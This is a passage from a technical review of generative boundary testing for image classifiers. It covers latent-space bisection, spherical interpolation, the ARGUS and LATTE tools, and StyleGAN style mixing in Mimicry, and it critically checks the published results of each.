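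A path may also cross the boundary several times. Suppose an image loses its source label at t = 0.2, regains it at 0.3 and loses it permanently at 0.8. The midpoint has the source label, so bisection discards the first half and finds the change at 0.8. It never tests between 0.2 and 0.3, where the image is closer to the original and a wrong label is more likely to be a clear mistake.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, combine truncation with a binary search for the smallest mixing weight that changes the label. Binary search is guaranteed to find this weight only if the label changes just once as the weight increases. A precaution that takes little compute is to classify about 20 evenly spaced points first and then bisect every interval whose ends have different labels.

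Continuity also doesn't guarantee that an image at the boundary will make sense to people. When Karimi and colleagues bisected in pixel space between an image of trousers and one of a pullover, the resulting images contained both garments. A near tie between the two classes is a reasonable output for such an image and reveals little about how the classifier handles clothes. The middle of a path between latent codes can also decode into something unrecognisable.

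### Small steps in the code and in the image

After ten halvings, the two codes are less than a thousandth of the path apart, but their images may differ more than that suggests. How quickly the image changes as the code moves depends on the generator and can vary greatly along the path. For example, a 5 might only lean slightly over the first 60% of the path, and then the gap in its lower curve might close almost at once.

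Suppose the image changes by 10 units in total along a path. At a steady rate, it would change by 0.01 units over a thousandth of the path. If half of the change instead took place within 1% of the path, the image would change by 0.5 units over a thousandth of the path in that stretch, fifty times as much. The label is also more likely to change there, because the image changes most there.

A tester who wants two similar images should therefore measure the distance between the decoded images and keep halving the interval between the codes until that distance is small enough. This will eventually work if the generator is continuous, but the number of steps can't be predicted from the distance between the codes. The same caution applies to SINVAD, which measures closeness to the starting image by the distance between codes. StyleGAN's mapping network, which computes the intermediate latent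 code, makes the image change at a more even rate, but not a constant one.

### Why the middle of a straight path is unusual

Many generators learn to decode latent codes whose numbers come independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of such a code is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Since each square averages 1, a code of d numbers has a typical length of √d.

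StyleGAN codes commonly contain 512 numbers, and the Euclidean length of a random code is typically about 22.6. The standard deviation is only about 0.7, so almost all random codes lie in a thin shell at that distance from zero.

The midpoint of two independent codes does not lie in this shell. Each of its numbers is the average of two independent numbers, which halves the variance from 1 to 1/2. The expected squared length falls from 512 to 256, and the typical length falls to 16, more than nine standard deviations below normal. At other points on the line, the squared length is about

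512 × ((1 − t)² + t²)

which gives a length of 17.9 a quarter of the way along. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, gives the same argument for 100 numbers, where the length falls from about 10 to 7 at the midpoint.

This is a problem for boundary testing because the label often changes near the middle of the path, where the codes are least like those the generator learned from. If the image deteriorates there, the label may change because the generator's output is poor rather than because the classifier handles realistic images badly. White shows sequences of GAN images that share the same two endpoints. The straight path produces weak images near the middle, and a curved path does not. The evidence is visual, and he does not measure how often the problem occurs.

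His remedy is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

slerp(z₀, z₁; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] z₀ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] z₁

Here θ is the angle between the two codes. White took the formula from Shoemake, who introduced it in 1985 for animating rotations. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) notes that the cosine of the angle between two such vectors is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of entries. For 512 entries, this is 0.044. With an angle of 90°, each code has a weight of 0.707 at the midpoint instead of 0.5, which restores the length to 22.6.

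*A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) states that if two latent codes have the same length, every point on the arc between them has that length too. As the number of dimensions grows, the distribution of codes on the arc also approaches that of random codes, unlike the distribution of codes on the straight line.

Bisection works the same way on the arc, because the arc is also continuous. However, the arc passes through different codes than the straight line, so the search may find a different boundary image or even a border with a different class.

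The formula breaks down when the angle is close to zero, because the numerators and the denominator all approach zero. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* switches to a rescaled straight line below an angle of 0.0001 radians. A program that started with a right angle and computed a new arc between the ends of each remaining interval would reach that limit after 14 halvings. Keeping the original ends and changing only t avoids the problem.

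A latent code of the right length can still produce a poor image. White warns that a latent space may contain "dead zones", areas that random codes could reach but that the trained model does not use for realistic images.

*Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) adds that spherical interpolation has performed poorly between codes recovered from natural images rather than drawn at random from the model's distribution. Testers who start with real test images may therefore benefit less from spherical interpolation than the calculation for random codes suggests.

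### ARGUS: a fixed step towards another class

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) uses linear interpolation to cause errors rather than to locate a boundary. Its tool, ARGUS, moves a latent code a fixed fraction of the way towards the code of an image from another class and checks whether the label changes.

ARGUS uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which has a codebook, a learned list of vectors, between its encoder and decoder. The quantiser replaces each encoder vector with the nearest codebook entry, and the decoder builds the image from these entries. During training, the model learns to rebuild images accurately while keeping the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries close to each other.

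ARGUS generates a test image in four steps:

1. Encode the original image and an image from another class.
2. Blend the two codes as (1 − λ) × original + λ × other, where the blending factor λ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.
3. Replace each vector in the blend with the nearest codebook entry.
4. Decode the result.

The blend is the point z(t) at t = λ. ARGUS uses the classifier only after it makes the image, to check the label.

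To make the results more realistic, Duan and colleagues add two discriminators in a further round of training. One learns to distinguish blended codes from original codes, and the other decoded blends from original images. The VQ-VAE learns to produce blends that both discriminators classify as originals. ARGUS generates tests without the discriminators, but Duan and colleagues advise using the same λ as in training. This makes ARGUS awkward to combine with bisection, which has to try many values of λ.

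### How often ARGUS changes the label

Duan and colleagues tested ARGUS on six classifiers, two each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the first 50 classes of ImageNet. For each dataset, they chose ten original images at random and blended each with 30,000 images from the other classes.

ARGUS was compared with four earlier tools. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT use information from inside the network to choose pixel changes. DiffChaser looks for images that a network and a compressed copy of it classify differently. The error rate is the percentage of generated images that the classifier misclassifies, assuming the original label is still correct.

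| Method | LeNet-4 (MNIST) | LeNet-5 (MNIST) | VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | VGG19 (ImageNet) | ResNet50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | 23.5% | 20.9% | 30.3% | 29.4% | 38.1% | 36.6% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.2 | 32.2% | 31.3% | 40.1% | 40.0% | 46.2% | 49.2% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | 45.6% | 43.8% | 55.1% | 48.0% | 61.4% | 62.8% |
| ADAPT | 18.8% | 19.6% | 43.8% | 38.9% | 14.9% | 18.0% |
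| DLFuzz | 11.2% | 8.4% | 38.1% | 39.1% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| DeepXplore | 12.6% | 14.2% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| DiffChaser | 2.5% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 1.3% |

With λ = 0.3, ARGUS has the highest error rate for every classifier. Duan and colleagues claim that its rate is up to four times that of the best earlier tool, which holds for VGG19 (61.4% against 14.9%). The CIFAR-10 results contradict their other claim, that ARGUS has a clear advantage at every blending factor. With λ = 0.1, ADAPT and DLFuzz each cause more errors than ARGUS on both CIFAR-10 classifiers, and with λ = 0.2, ADAPT still causes more on VGG16. DiffChaser's rates are low partly because it has a different aim.

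The 300,000 blends per dataset also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from only ten original images. If the classifier already misclassifies the VQ-VAE's copies of two of them, those two alone could add nearly 20 percentage points to the error rate.

The results for LeNet-5 suggest that something like this may have happened. At λ = 0.1, the generated images are almost identical to the originals by a standard measure of similarity, but the classifier mislabels about a fifth of them. The published comparison starts at λ = 0.1, so it doesn't include a test at λ = 0, where ARGUS would encode and decode the originals without blending them. Such a test would separate errors caused by the VQ-VAE from errors caused by the blend.

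ARGUS also has a success rate of 100%, meaning every original led to at least one error. This is easy to achieve with 30,000 attempts per image.

Some of the success rates for the earlier tools are also hard to reconcile with the described procedure. DiffChaser's rate on VGG19 is 43.5%, for example, but the nearest averages possible with ten images and three runs are 43.3% and 46.7%. Duan and colleagues may have used a different number of images or runs for those tools.

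### Realism, diversity and retraining

To measure realism, Duan and colleagues compared each generated image with its original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As λ rose from 0.1 to 0.3, SSIM fell from 0.99 to 0.88 on LeNet-5, from 0.92 to 0.66 on ResNet18 and from 0.90 to 0.58 on ResNet50. They report that even the lowest of these values were better than those of the earlier tools.

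Ten students also compared 140 images generated from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the originals. They rated each image from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and ranked the seven versions of each original. Images from ARGUS averaged above 3 even with λ = 0.3, while those from most of the earlier tools averaged below 2.

Neither test checks whether an altered image still shows its original class. The students judged how similar the images were to the originals, but nobody asked them which class each image showed. The error rates therefore measure how often the classifier's label changed, and an unknown share of those changes may be correct.

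Diversity here means the number of different wrong labels that each original produces. On ResNet18 it rose from 4.4 at λ = 0.1 to 8.9 at λ = 0.3, out of a possible 9. Much of this follows from the design, because ARGUS blends every original with equal numbers of images from all the other classes. The lower blending factors may be more useful to a tester. If a small step towards only four classes changes the label, those classes are probably the closest neighbours along the paths tested. When steps towards almost every class change the label, the count no longer distinguishes near neighbours from distant ones.

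Duan and colleagues also added 1,000 generated images to the training data and trained three of the classifiers for ten more passes. For comparison, they added 1,000 ordinary images from the test set instead.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | With ordinary images | With ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | With ARGUS, λ = 0.2 | With ARGUS, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 98.12% | 98.21% | 98.43% | 99.28% | 99.18% |
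| ResNet18 | 85.24% | 85.72% | 86.29% | 87.46% | 88.02% |
| ResNet50 | 75.52% | 75.79% | 75.93% | 76.21% | 76.47% |

The gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are large for so few images. If the generated images kept their original labels in training, as the method implies, the gains are indirect evidence that most of those labels were reasonable.

The results do not show that finding errors was what helped, because blended images can improve training just by adding variety. For comparison, the experiment would have needed blends that the classifier already got right and images from the earlier tools, but it included neither. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to improve a classifier, but one who wants to know where it fails needs that comparison.

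### From a fixed step to a boundary

If the decoded original had the right label and the image at λ = 0.3 has a wrong one, the path left the source region somewhere between 0 and 0.3. The image at 0.3 may be far beyond the boundary, with a probability of 0.99 for the new class. Halving the interval about eight times would locate a label change to within roughly a thousandth of the full path, but ARGUS does not do this.

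Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) present a successor, LATTE, in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. It also uses a fixed step instead of searching for the boundary. It divides the line between the two codes into ten equal parts and by default uses the third point, which is again t = 0.3. When the researchers tried the first through fifth points, the number of label changes levelled off around the third or fourth, while the images continued to move away from the originals.

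They also interpret a label change more cautiously, as a sign of an unstable decision rather than a definitive error.

The LATTE study also measures the classifier's uncertainty along the path with the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which gives 0 when one class has all the probability and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when two classes share it equally. On MNIST, the uncertainty typically rose at the intermediate points, as one would expect on the way to a boundary. It then levelled off towards the far end. A fall would be more natural there, because the far end is an ordinary digit from another class, which an accurate classifier should label with little doubt. High uncertainty could also come from poor decoding, so the curve alone does not locate the boundary.

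The counts of label changes should also be treated with some caution. The count for LeNet-5 is 2,875 in the main results but more than 4,300 in the discussion of step sizes, for what appears to be the same default setting.

### Jumps caused by the codebook

The quantiser further limits both ARGUS and LATTE for boundary testing. The blended code changes smoothly with t, but the decoder receives only codebook entries. Each vector keeps the same entry until another becomes nearer, then switches abruptly. The decoded image therefore stays exactly the same over a range of t and then jumps.

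Suppose one part of the code is a single number that moves from 0 to 1 as t does, and the codebook contains the entries 0, 0.4 and 1. The quantiser returns 0 until t reaches 0.2, then 0.4 until t reaches 0.7, and then 1. A blend with t = 0.1 leaves this part of the code unchanged. If every other part also stayed unchanged, the decoded image would be identical to the decoded original.

The generator is then no longer continuous, so a tie is not guaranteed. Bisection still finds a label change, but the source class's probability might jump from 0.55 to 0.44 and the target's from 0.41 to 0.52, with no image in between. The two images on either side of the jump may be a valid frontier pair, even though the path contains no boundary input.

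The jump also limits how similar the pair can be. If an image has 49 vectors and each switches codebook entries three times along the path, there are 147 switches and at most 148 different images. Eight halvings reduce the interval to 1/256 of the path, which will often contain a single switch. Further halving then returns the same two images, however close their blended codes become. A larger codebook can make the jumps smaller but not remove them.

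An ordinary VAE avoids the jumps because it has no codebook. When Duan and colleagues replaced the codebook model in ARGUS with an ordinary VAE, the similarity index on ResNet18 with λ = 0.2 fell from 0.82 to 0.66 and the error rate fell from 40% to 32%. The VAE would let bisection approach an exact tie, but its images were less faithful to the originals.

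## Style mixing by swapping generator layers

Blending two latent codes changes every part of an image at once. Between a 5 and a 6, the slant, stroke width and lower curve may all change, so a tester who sees the classifier's label switch partway cannot tell which changes caused it. StyleGAN allows more selective changes because each layer of its generator receives the code separately. A tester can give some layers the code of a second image and keep the first image's code in the others.

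*Deep Learning System Boundary Testing through Latent Space Style Mixing* (Abdellatif, Chen and colleagues, August 2024) presented the first version of Mimicry, which makes its test images this way.

### How StyleGAN builds an image in layers

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, split the generator into two networks. The mapping network turns a random latent code z into an intermediate latent code w, each with 512 numbers. The synthesis network then makes the image. It starts from a 4 × 4 grid of learned values, the same for every image, and repeatedly doubles the resolution, with two layers at each resolution, so a generator for faces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has 18 layers.

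Each layer has its own learned formula for turning w into a style, which consists of one scale and one shift for every feature map in the layer. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some visual pattern, such as a curved edge, appears at each position. The style adjusts every value x in the map:

new x = scale × (x − mean of the map) / (standard deviation of the map) + shift

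If a map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns a value of 14 into 1. A scale of 3 and a shift of 0.5 then turn it into 3.5. If an earlier style had doubled the whole map, the mean would be 20, the standard deviation 8 and the value 28, and the result would still be 3.5. Each style therefore sets the balance of patterns for only one layer, until the next style overrides it, so changing the style in one layer can leave most of the image unchanged.

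Ordinarily, all layers receive the same w. In style mixing, some layers receive the w of one image and the rest receive the w of another. When Karras and colleagues mixed pairs of faces, the effect depended on the resolution of the layers they copied:

- Coarse layers (4 × 4 and 8 × 8) carried over the pose, the shape of the face, the general hair style and glasses.
- Middle layers (16 × 16 and 32 × 32) carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open.
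- Fine layers (64 × 64 and above) carried over mainly the colours and the fine texture.

During training, the StyleGAN generator made 90% of its images from two codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer, which prepared it for style mixing. The Fréchet inception distance compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. For images mixed from two codes, this training reduced the distance from 8.22 to 5.11. Images from a single code scored 4.40, so mixed images were still slightly less realistic. A tester who downloads a ready-made StyleGAN should check that its training included mixing.

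### Entanglement

A latent space is entangled when a step in one direction changes several features at once. A straight path between two images can then pass through images with a feature that neither endpoint has. For example, a path from a 5 to a 6 might pass through a 9.

Karras and colleagues explain why some entanglement in z is hard to avoid. Suppose a training set contains thin upright, thick upright and thin slanted digits, but no thick slanted ones. The codes z are drawn from a fixed distribution with no gaps, so the generator has to fill the region where thick slanted digits would be with the other combinations. As a result, thickness and slant change unevenly along a straight line through z. The codes w do not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap for the missing combination and let each feature vary along a straight line.

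Training doesn't require the latent code to have separate features, but the researchers expected it to because realistic images should be easier to make from such a code. They tested this on faces with two measures. Perceptual path length uses a network fitted to human judgements of similarity to measure how sharply the image changes over tiny steps along a path between two codes. Separability measures how well a flat surface through the latent space divides the codes by attributes such as gender. Lower scores are better on both measures, and a perfect separability score is 1.

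| Generator and code | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional generator, z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| StyleGAN without noise inputs, w | 446.2 | 3.61 |
| StyleGAN with noise inputs, w | 200.5 | 3.54 |
| The same, with 90% mixed images in training, w | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The style-based design with w improved separability on its own, but it shortened the path only when each layer also received random noise, which then determined details such as the placement of single hairs. Training on mixed images, which prepares a generator for style mixing, then lengthened the path by about a sixth, so it seems to make w slightly more entangled. Abdellatif and colleagues rely on these findings about faces and did not repeat the measurements for their own generators of digits, clothes and small photographs.

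### Mimicry's search

Mimicry uses a conditional StyleGAN, in which the mapping network receives a requested class along with the random code. The search has six steps:

1. Generate a source image of a class that the tester chooses, and discard it if the classifier gives it another label.
2. Take the class with the second-highest probability as the target class.
3. Generate a latent code for the target class.
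4. Copy the styles of certain layers from the target code into the source code, make the mixed image and classify it.
5. If the label has changed, check whether the mixed image is close enough to the source image. Stop if it is; otherwise remember the best pair so far.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each permitted combination of layers, then return to step 2 and draw a new target code.

Suppose the source image is a 3 and the classifier gives it these invented probabilities: 0.62 for 3, 0.21 for 8, 0.09 for 5, 0.04 for 9, 0.02 for 2, and 0.01 each for 0 and 7. The target class is 8, so Mimicry generates an 8 and might get the following results, where SSIM is the structural similarity index between the mixed and source images.

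| Layers copied from the 8 | Label | SSIM | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | | Continue |
| 6 | 3 | | Continue |
| 5 | 3 | | Continue |
| 4 | 8 | 0.91 | Too different, remember |
| 3 | 3 | | Continue |
| 5 and 6 | 8 | 0.96 | Close enough, stop |

The source image and the last mixed image are a frontier pair if people see a 3 in both. The mixed image isn't necessarily a boundary input, because Mimicry accepts it whether the classifier assigns 8 a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

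The published algorithm replaces the source image's probabilities with those of the latest mixed image, so the target class can change between rounds. It also never classifies the target image, so Mimicry copies that image's styles even if the generator failed to produce a proper 8.

### The permitted layers

A generator for images of 32 × 32 pixels has eight styles, numbered 0 to 7, which allow 2⁸ = 256 choices of what to copy. Abdellatif and colleagues call styles 0 to 2 coarse, 3 to 6 middle and 7 fine. They excluded the coarse styles because these determine the basic form of an image, and copying them would be likely to change what it shows. The remaining five styles still allow 31 combinations, of which they permitted eight:

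- one style alone: 7, 6, 5, 4 or 3
- two styles from the same block: 5 and 6, or 3 and 4
- all four middle styles: 3, 4, 5 and 6

They included whole blocks because neighbouring styles can be entangled, and separating them occasionally produces strange images.

Excluding the coarse styles makes label preservation more likely but cannot ensure it. The class enters the generator through the mapping network, so every layer's copy of w for an 8 depends on that class, and training does not confine the class information to particular layers. In the bedroom images that Karras and colleagues generated, the coarse styles controlled the camera's viewpoint and the middle styles selected the furniture, so swapping the middle styles could change the correct label if the classifier had to tell a bed from a sofa.

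*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019) had earlier avoided this problem by assuming that the mixed part of the code does not influence the label. It varied images by mixing in the finer styles of other images, and under this assumption any new label is an error. Mimicry takes its styles from the class that the image is meant to approach, so a new label may be correct.

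The exclusion also leaves part of the classifier's behaviour untested. Mimicry does not copy the target's pose or overall shape, so it will rarely reveal a classifier's errors on steeply slanted digits unless the source digit is already slanted.

### The closeness constraint

Mimicry accepts a mixed image m as close to its source image o if

SSIM(o, m) > 0.95 and 0 < ‖o − m‖ < 1.2 × ‖o‖

where ‖o‖ is the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of the list of pixel values. The factor 1.2 comes from a threshold of 0.2. Abdellatif and colleagues chose both thresholds after a trial with 100 source images.

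The condition on the Euclidean distance excludes very little. If m is completely black, all its pixel values are 0, so ‖o − m‖ equals ‖o‖ and the image passes. The researchers' explanation of the formula describes a different condition, that the length of m itself must be less than 1.2 × ‖o‖, but a black image passes that as well. In practice, nearly all the filtering depends on the SSIM threshold.

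### Success rates with and without the constraint

The study covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN in greyscale and CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifier came from the DeepJanus materials and had an accuracy of 99.11%, the same as the good classifier in the DeepJanus study. The other classifiers had accuracies between 93.58% and 97.47%.

For each dataset, Abdellatif and colleagues generated 2,000 source images that the classifier labelled correctly. Two researchers then independently checked the class of each image and kept only those they agreed on. This removes the usual doubt about the class of a generated starting image.

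The final set contained 200 source images per dataset. For half of them, the classifier was fully confident, with a reported probability of 1.0 for the right class. Softmax never reaches 1, so the other probabilities must have been so small that rounding removed them, which left Mimicry without a meaningful second class. For the other half, the classifier was partially confident, which meant any probability below 1.0, even 0.999.

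Mimicry ran two searches of up to 100 rounds from each source image. One accepted any wrong label, and the other accepted only the target class. The table gives successes per 100 source images, with the number that also met the closeness constraint in brackets.

| Dataset | Partial confidence, any wrong label | Partial confidence, target class | Full confidence, any wrong label | Full confidence, target class |
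|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 (85) | 82 (52) | 64 (24) | 8 (1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99 (80) | 99 (81) | 77 (3) | 17 (0) |
| SVHN | 100 (85) | 100 (83) | 71 (1) | 13 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 (70) | 100 (71) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) |

The researchers summarise these results as success rates of about 97% for partial confidence and 55% for full confidence. Both figures match the table (778 and 443 successes out of 800), but they include pairs that failed the closeness constraint. If only pairs that met the constraint count as successes, the rates are 76% and less than 4%. Only 29 of the 800 searches from fully confident images produced a close pair, and 25 of those were on MNIST.

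The text also gives the wrong success rates for targeted testing on partially confident images. The 98% to 100% it reports counts any wrong label as a success. When the new label must be the target class, the rate falls to 82% on MNIST and barely changes on the other three datasets.

The 2024 version therefore worked well for finding frontier pairs when the classifier was already somewhat uncertain about the source image. When the classifier was fully confident, the method usually found either nothing or a misclassified image that looked quite different from the source. Such an image can still expose an error, but an ordinary misclassification search could also find it.

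Abdellatif and colleagues also report that the search was 5 to 19 times faster for partially confident images, depending on the dataset. Much of that difference comes from the stopping rule. Mimicry stops early only when a pair meets the closeness constraint, so a search that never finds such a pair runs for all 100 rounds, even if the label changed in the first round. On CIFAR-10, no search from a fully confident image could stop early.

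### Whether people recognised the images

Seventeen people, recruited from the researchers' personal contacts, named the class in a sample of the images or marked them as unrecognisable. Overall validity was about 81% and label preservation about 65%. If those rates hold for the remaining images, people would not see the source class in roughly a third of the supposed errors.

The two averages differ from the simple means of the published results for each dataset and configuration, which are 86% and 72%. This is probably because CIFAR-10 contributed 36 of the 90 Mimicry images and the other datasets 18 each, and people found the CIFAR-10 images hardest to recognise. Weighting the datasets by number of images gives about 83% and 66%.

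The researchers conclude that accepting any wrong label generally gives better validity and label preservation than requiring the target class. Differences between configurations deserve little trust, however, because the researchers divided the 90 images among 28 combinations of dataset and configuration, or about three images each. Some combinations had only one close pair to begin with.

The pattern for CIFAR-10 is clearer because it is consistent across all configurations. Label preservation was between 39% and 67%. The search from fully confident images always succeeded when any wrong label counted, but no pair met the closeness constraint, and people recognised the source class in only 40% of the answers. The highest success rate for fully confident images therefore coincided with some of the weakest evidence of actual errors.

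### The comparison with DeepJanus

Abdellatif and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus on the three datasets whose images DeepJanus can represent as curves. They used the searches that accepted any wrong label and counted the pairs from all 200 source images.

| Dataset | Mimicry, all pairs | Mimicry, pairs within the constraint | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 162 | 109 | 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 176 | 83 | 88 |
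| SVHN | 171 | 86 | 31 |

The published advantages of 157%, 100% and 452% are based on all of Mimicry's pairs. When only the close pairs are counted, Mimicry still leads by 73% on MNIST and 177% on SVHN but falls slightly behind on Fashion-MNIST.

Which count is fairer depends on whether DeepJanus's pairs had to meet the same constraint. They probably did not. The researchers ran DeepJanus with its default settings and do not mention filtering its results afterwards. Riccio and Tonella designed it to favour similar pairs but set no fixed limit on the distance or SSIM within a pair. Its counts of 63, 88 and 31 may therefore also include pairs that would fail the constraint, and a fair count within the constraint would require measuring DeepJanus's pairs.

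Mimicry and DeepJanus also count pairs differently. Mimicry can return one pair for each source image, however similar it is to the pairs from other images. DeepJanus keeps only pairs that are far enough from each other, and Riccio and Tonella advise testers to adjust the required distance until the archive is the size they want. A smaller distance would have increased DeepJanus's totals without improving its search. DeepJanus also ran for 1,000 iterations in the comparison, while the original digit experiments ran for 4,000 generations.

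Label coverage, the share of possible wrong labels that a tool reaches, depends less on near-duplicates. Mimicry reached 0.64 on MNIST and DeepJanus 0.49, while the two were almost level on Fashion-MNIST, at 0.74 and 0.72. Mimicry had a large lead on SVHN, with 0.80 to DeepJanus's 0.23. This fits the earlier evidence that curves represent handwritten digits well and photographed house numbers poorly.

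Mimicry's reported validity in this comparison is 78% on Fashion-MNIST and 94% on SVHN. Neither figure can be an average of the detailed results, which range from 90% to 100% for Fashion-MNIST and from 71% to 90% for SVHN, but both would fit if the two were swapped. In that case, DeepJanus's images would be more valid than Mimicry's on SVHN (87% to 78%), contrary to the claim that Mimicry was better on all three datasets. That difference would still be uncertain with only 18 images per tool and dataset.

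The study does not compare Mimicry with any other search over latent codes, although SINVAD and plain interpolation between two codes were both available. Mimicry's advantage could therefore come from using a good generator rather than from mixing styles.

### Which layers changed the label

Unlike interpolation, style mixing can show which scale of detail was enough to change the label. If copying style 7 alone changes the label of a 3 to 8, but people still see the same 3 with slightly different shading, the classifier depends too much on fine detail. Swapping styles 3 to 6 is harder to interpret because it may also redraw part of the digit.

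For partially confident source images, Abdellatif and colleagues found successful swaps across nearly all the permitted combinations, with styles 6 and 7 frequent. The search order may partly explain why these two styles were frequent. The list of combinations begins with style 7, and if Mimicry follows the list, it never tries the middle styles once swapping style 7 has produced a close pair. In that case, the frequencies show the finest change that was sufficient, but not whether the classifier was more sensitive to fine detail than to shape.

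Images that the classifier labelled with full confidence usually had to be altered more before their label changed. Every successful combination included style 3 on SVHN and both styles 3 and 4 on CIFAR-10. Styles 3 and 4 are the permitted styles nearest to the excluded coarse ones. Most of these images also failed the closeness constraint.

A swap also replaces a style completely, so the 2024 version tries only the source's style and the target's style, not the continuous range of blends between them. Some of those blends might bring the two leading classes much closer to a tie. By skipping them, the method can jump from a confident 3 to a confident 8 and miss the boundary input between them. Weißl and colleagues later replaced the swaps with an adjustable weight for each layer.

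## Weighted style mixing guided by the classifier's confidence

Weißl and colleagues published the rewritten version of Mimicry in 2025. Each layer now has a weight that sets how much of the target's code it receives, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the classifier gives two classes nearly equal probability. The target class can change during the search, and the result no longer has to look like the source image. The new version therefore produces single boundary inputs rather than frontier pairs.

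### One weight per layer

Mimicry starts with an intermediate latent code w₀ for the source class and another, w_g, for the target class. Each layer of the generator receives the blend

w′ = κ w₀ + (1 − κ) w_g

with its own weight κ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the source's style, and a weight of 0 is the old swap.

For a generator of 32 × 32 images, the eight mixing weights define a point in an eight-dimensional cube. The source image is at the corner where all the weights are 1, and the target image is at the corner where they are all 0. Swapping layers can reach only corners, and the 2024 version tried eight of them. Ordinary interpolation uses the same weight in every layer, so it follows the diagonal from source to target. The new search can reach any point in the cube. It also changes the coarse layers, which the 2024 version did not, so it can vary pose and overall shape, which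 makes people more likely to see a different class in the result.

Bisection along the diagonal finds one crossing of the boundary with about twelve runs of the classifier. The crossings usually form a seven-dimensional surface inside the cube, so the same two codes can produce many different boundary inputs. One might combine the outline of a 5 with the stroke thickness of a 6, and another might do the reverse. The extra weights are useful mainly for producing this variety, since bisection can find a single near tie with much less computation.

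### How the search chooses the weights

The search needs only the classifier's probabilities and no access to its internal workings. It has five steps:

1. Generate a source image, classify it and take the class with the second-highest probability as the target.
2. Generate a latent code for the target class.
3. Create a population of random weight lists.
4. Make an image from each list, classify it and compute two scores.
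5. Combine and alter the better lists to make new ones, and return to step 4 until the query budget runs out.

The optimiser is AGE-MOEA-2. Like the NSGA-II in DeepJanus, it is an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals. AGE-MOEA-2 estimates the shape of the curve that the best compromises between these goals form, and uses it to keep the candidates spread out along the curve.

One score measures how evenly the classifier divides its confidence between two classes. The other rewards weight lists that differ from those of the parent population:

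novelty score = 1 − (distance to the nearest parent list) / √n

Here n is the number of weights, and √n is the greatest possible distance between two lists. Lower scores are better. If every weight differs by 0.1 from the nearest parent list, the score is 0.9, and if every weight differs by 1, the score is 0.

Weißl and colleagues point out that this score applies to the weights, not the images. Two distant lists of weights can still produce similar images, for example if they differ mainly in layers where the two codes have nearly the same effect.

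Letting the target change during the search helps Mimicry find a boundary, but it may not be between the classes the developer wanted to test. Suppose the search starts from a 5 with 6 as the target, but the probability of 9 rises faster. A search with a fixed target has to avoid the region of the 9s, while Mimicry can switch to the border between 5 and 9. The project page by Weißl and colleagues describes targeting as most useful when only some pairs of classes have a meaningful border. A fixed target is the safer choice in that case.

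### Dynamic confidence balance and boundary distance

The score for confidence is called the dynamic confidence balance. With one comparison class, it is

balance = |p_s − p_t| / (p_s + p_t)

where p_s is the probability of the source class and p_t that of the comparison class. With several comparison classes, the numerator is the average difference from the source class and the denominator is the total probability of all the classes involved. The search tries to make the balance as small as possible. (The paper's text says that the balance increases as the probabilities become more similar, but the printed formula does the opposite.)

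After the search, the study judges the results by their boundary distance. This is the Euclidean distance between the classifier's list of probabilities and an ideal list that gives 0.5 to the source class, 0.5 to the target class and 0 to all others. Four invented cases show how the two measures differ:

| p(source) | p(target) | p(third class) | Balance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
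| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.015 | 0.404 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.980 |

In the second row, the balance is 0.03 / 0.93 = 0.032 and the distance is √(0.02² + 0.05² + 0.07²) = 0.088. By both measures, this is a good boundary input.

In the last row, they contradict each other. The source and target classes tie exactly, so the balance is perfect, but the classifier is fairly sure the image shows something else. The distance of 0.980 is greater than that of a source image labelled with full confidence.

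Weißl and colleagues intended the balance to reward pairs of classes that together hold most of the probability. Dividing by their total has this effect only when the gap between them stays the same. A gap of 0.03 gives a balance of 0.032 if the total is 0.93 and 0.15 if the total is 0.20. When the gap is zero, the total makes no difference. The formula for softmax explains why: the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the raw scores of those two classes, z_s and z_t, so the balance can also be written as

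balance = tanh(|z_s − z_t| / 2)

No other class appears in this expression. A third class can take over the image without making the balance any worse.

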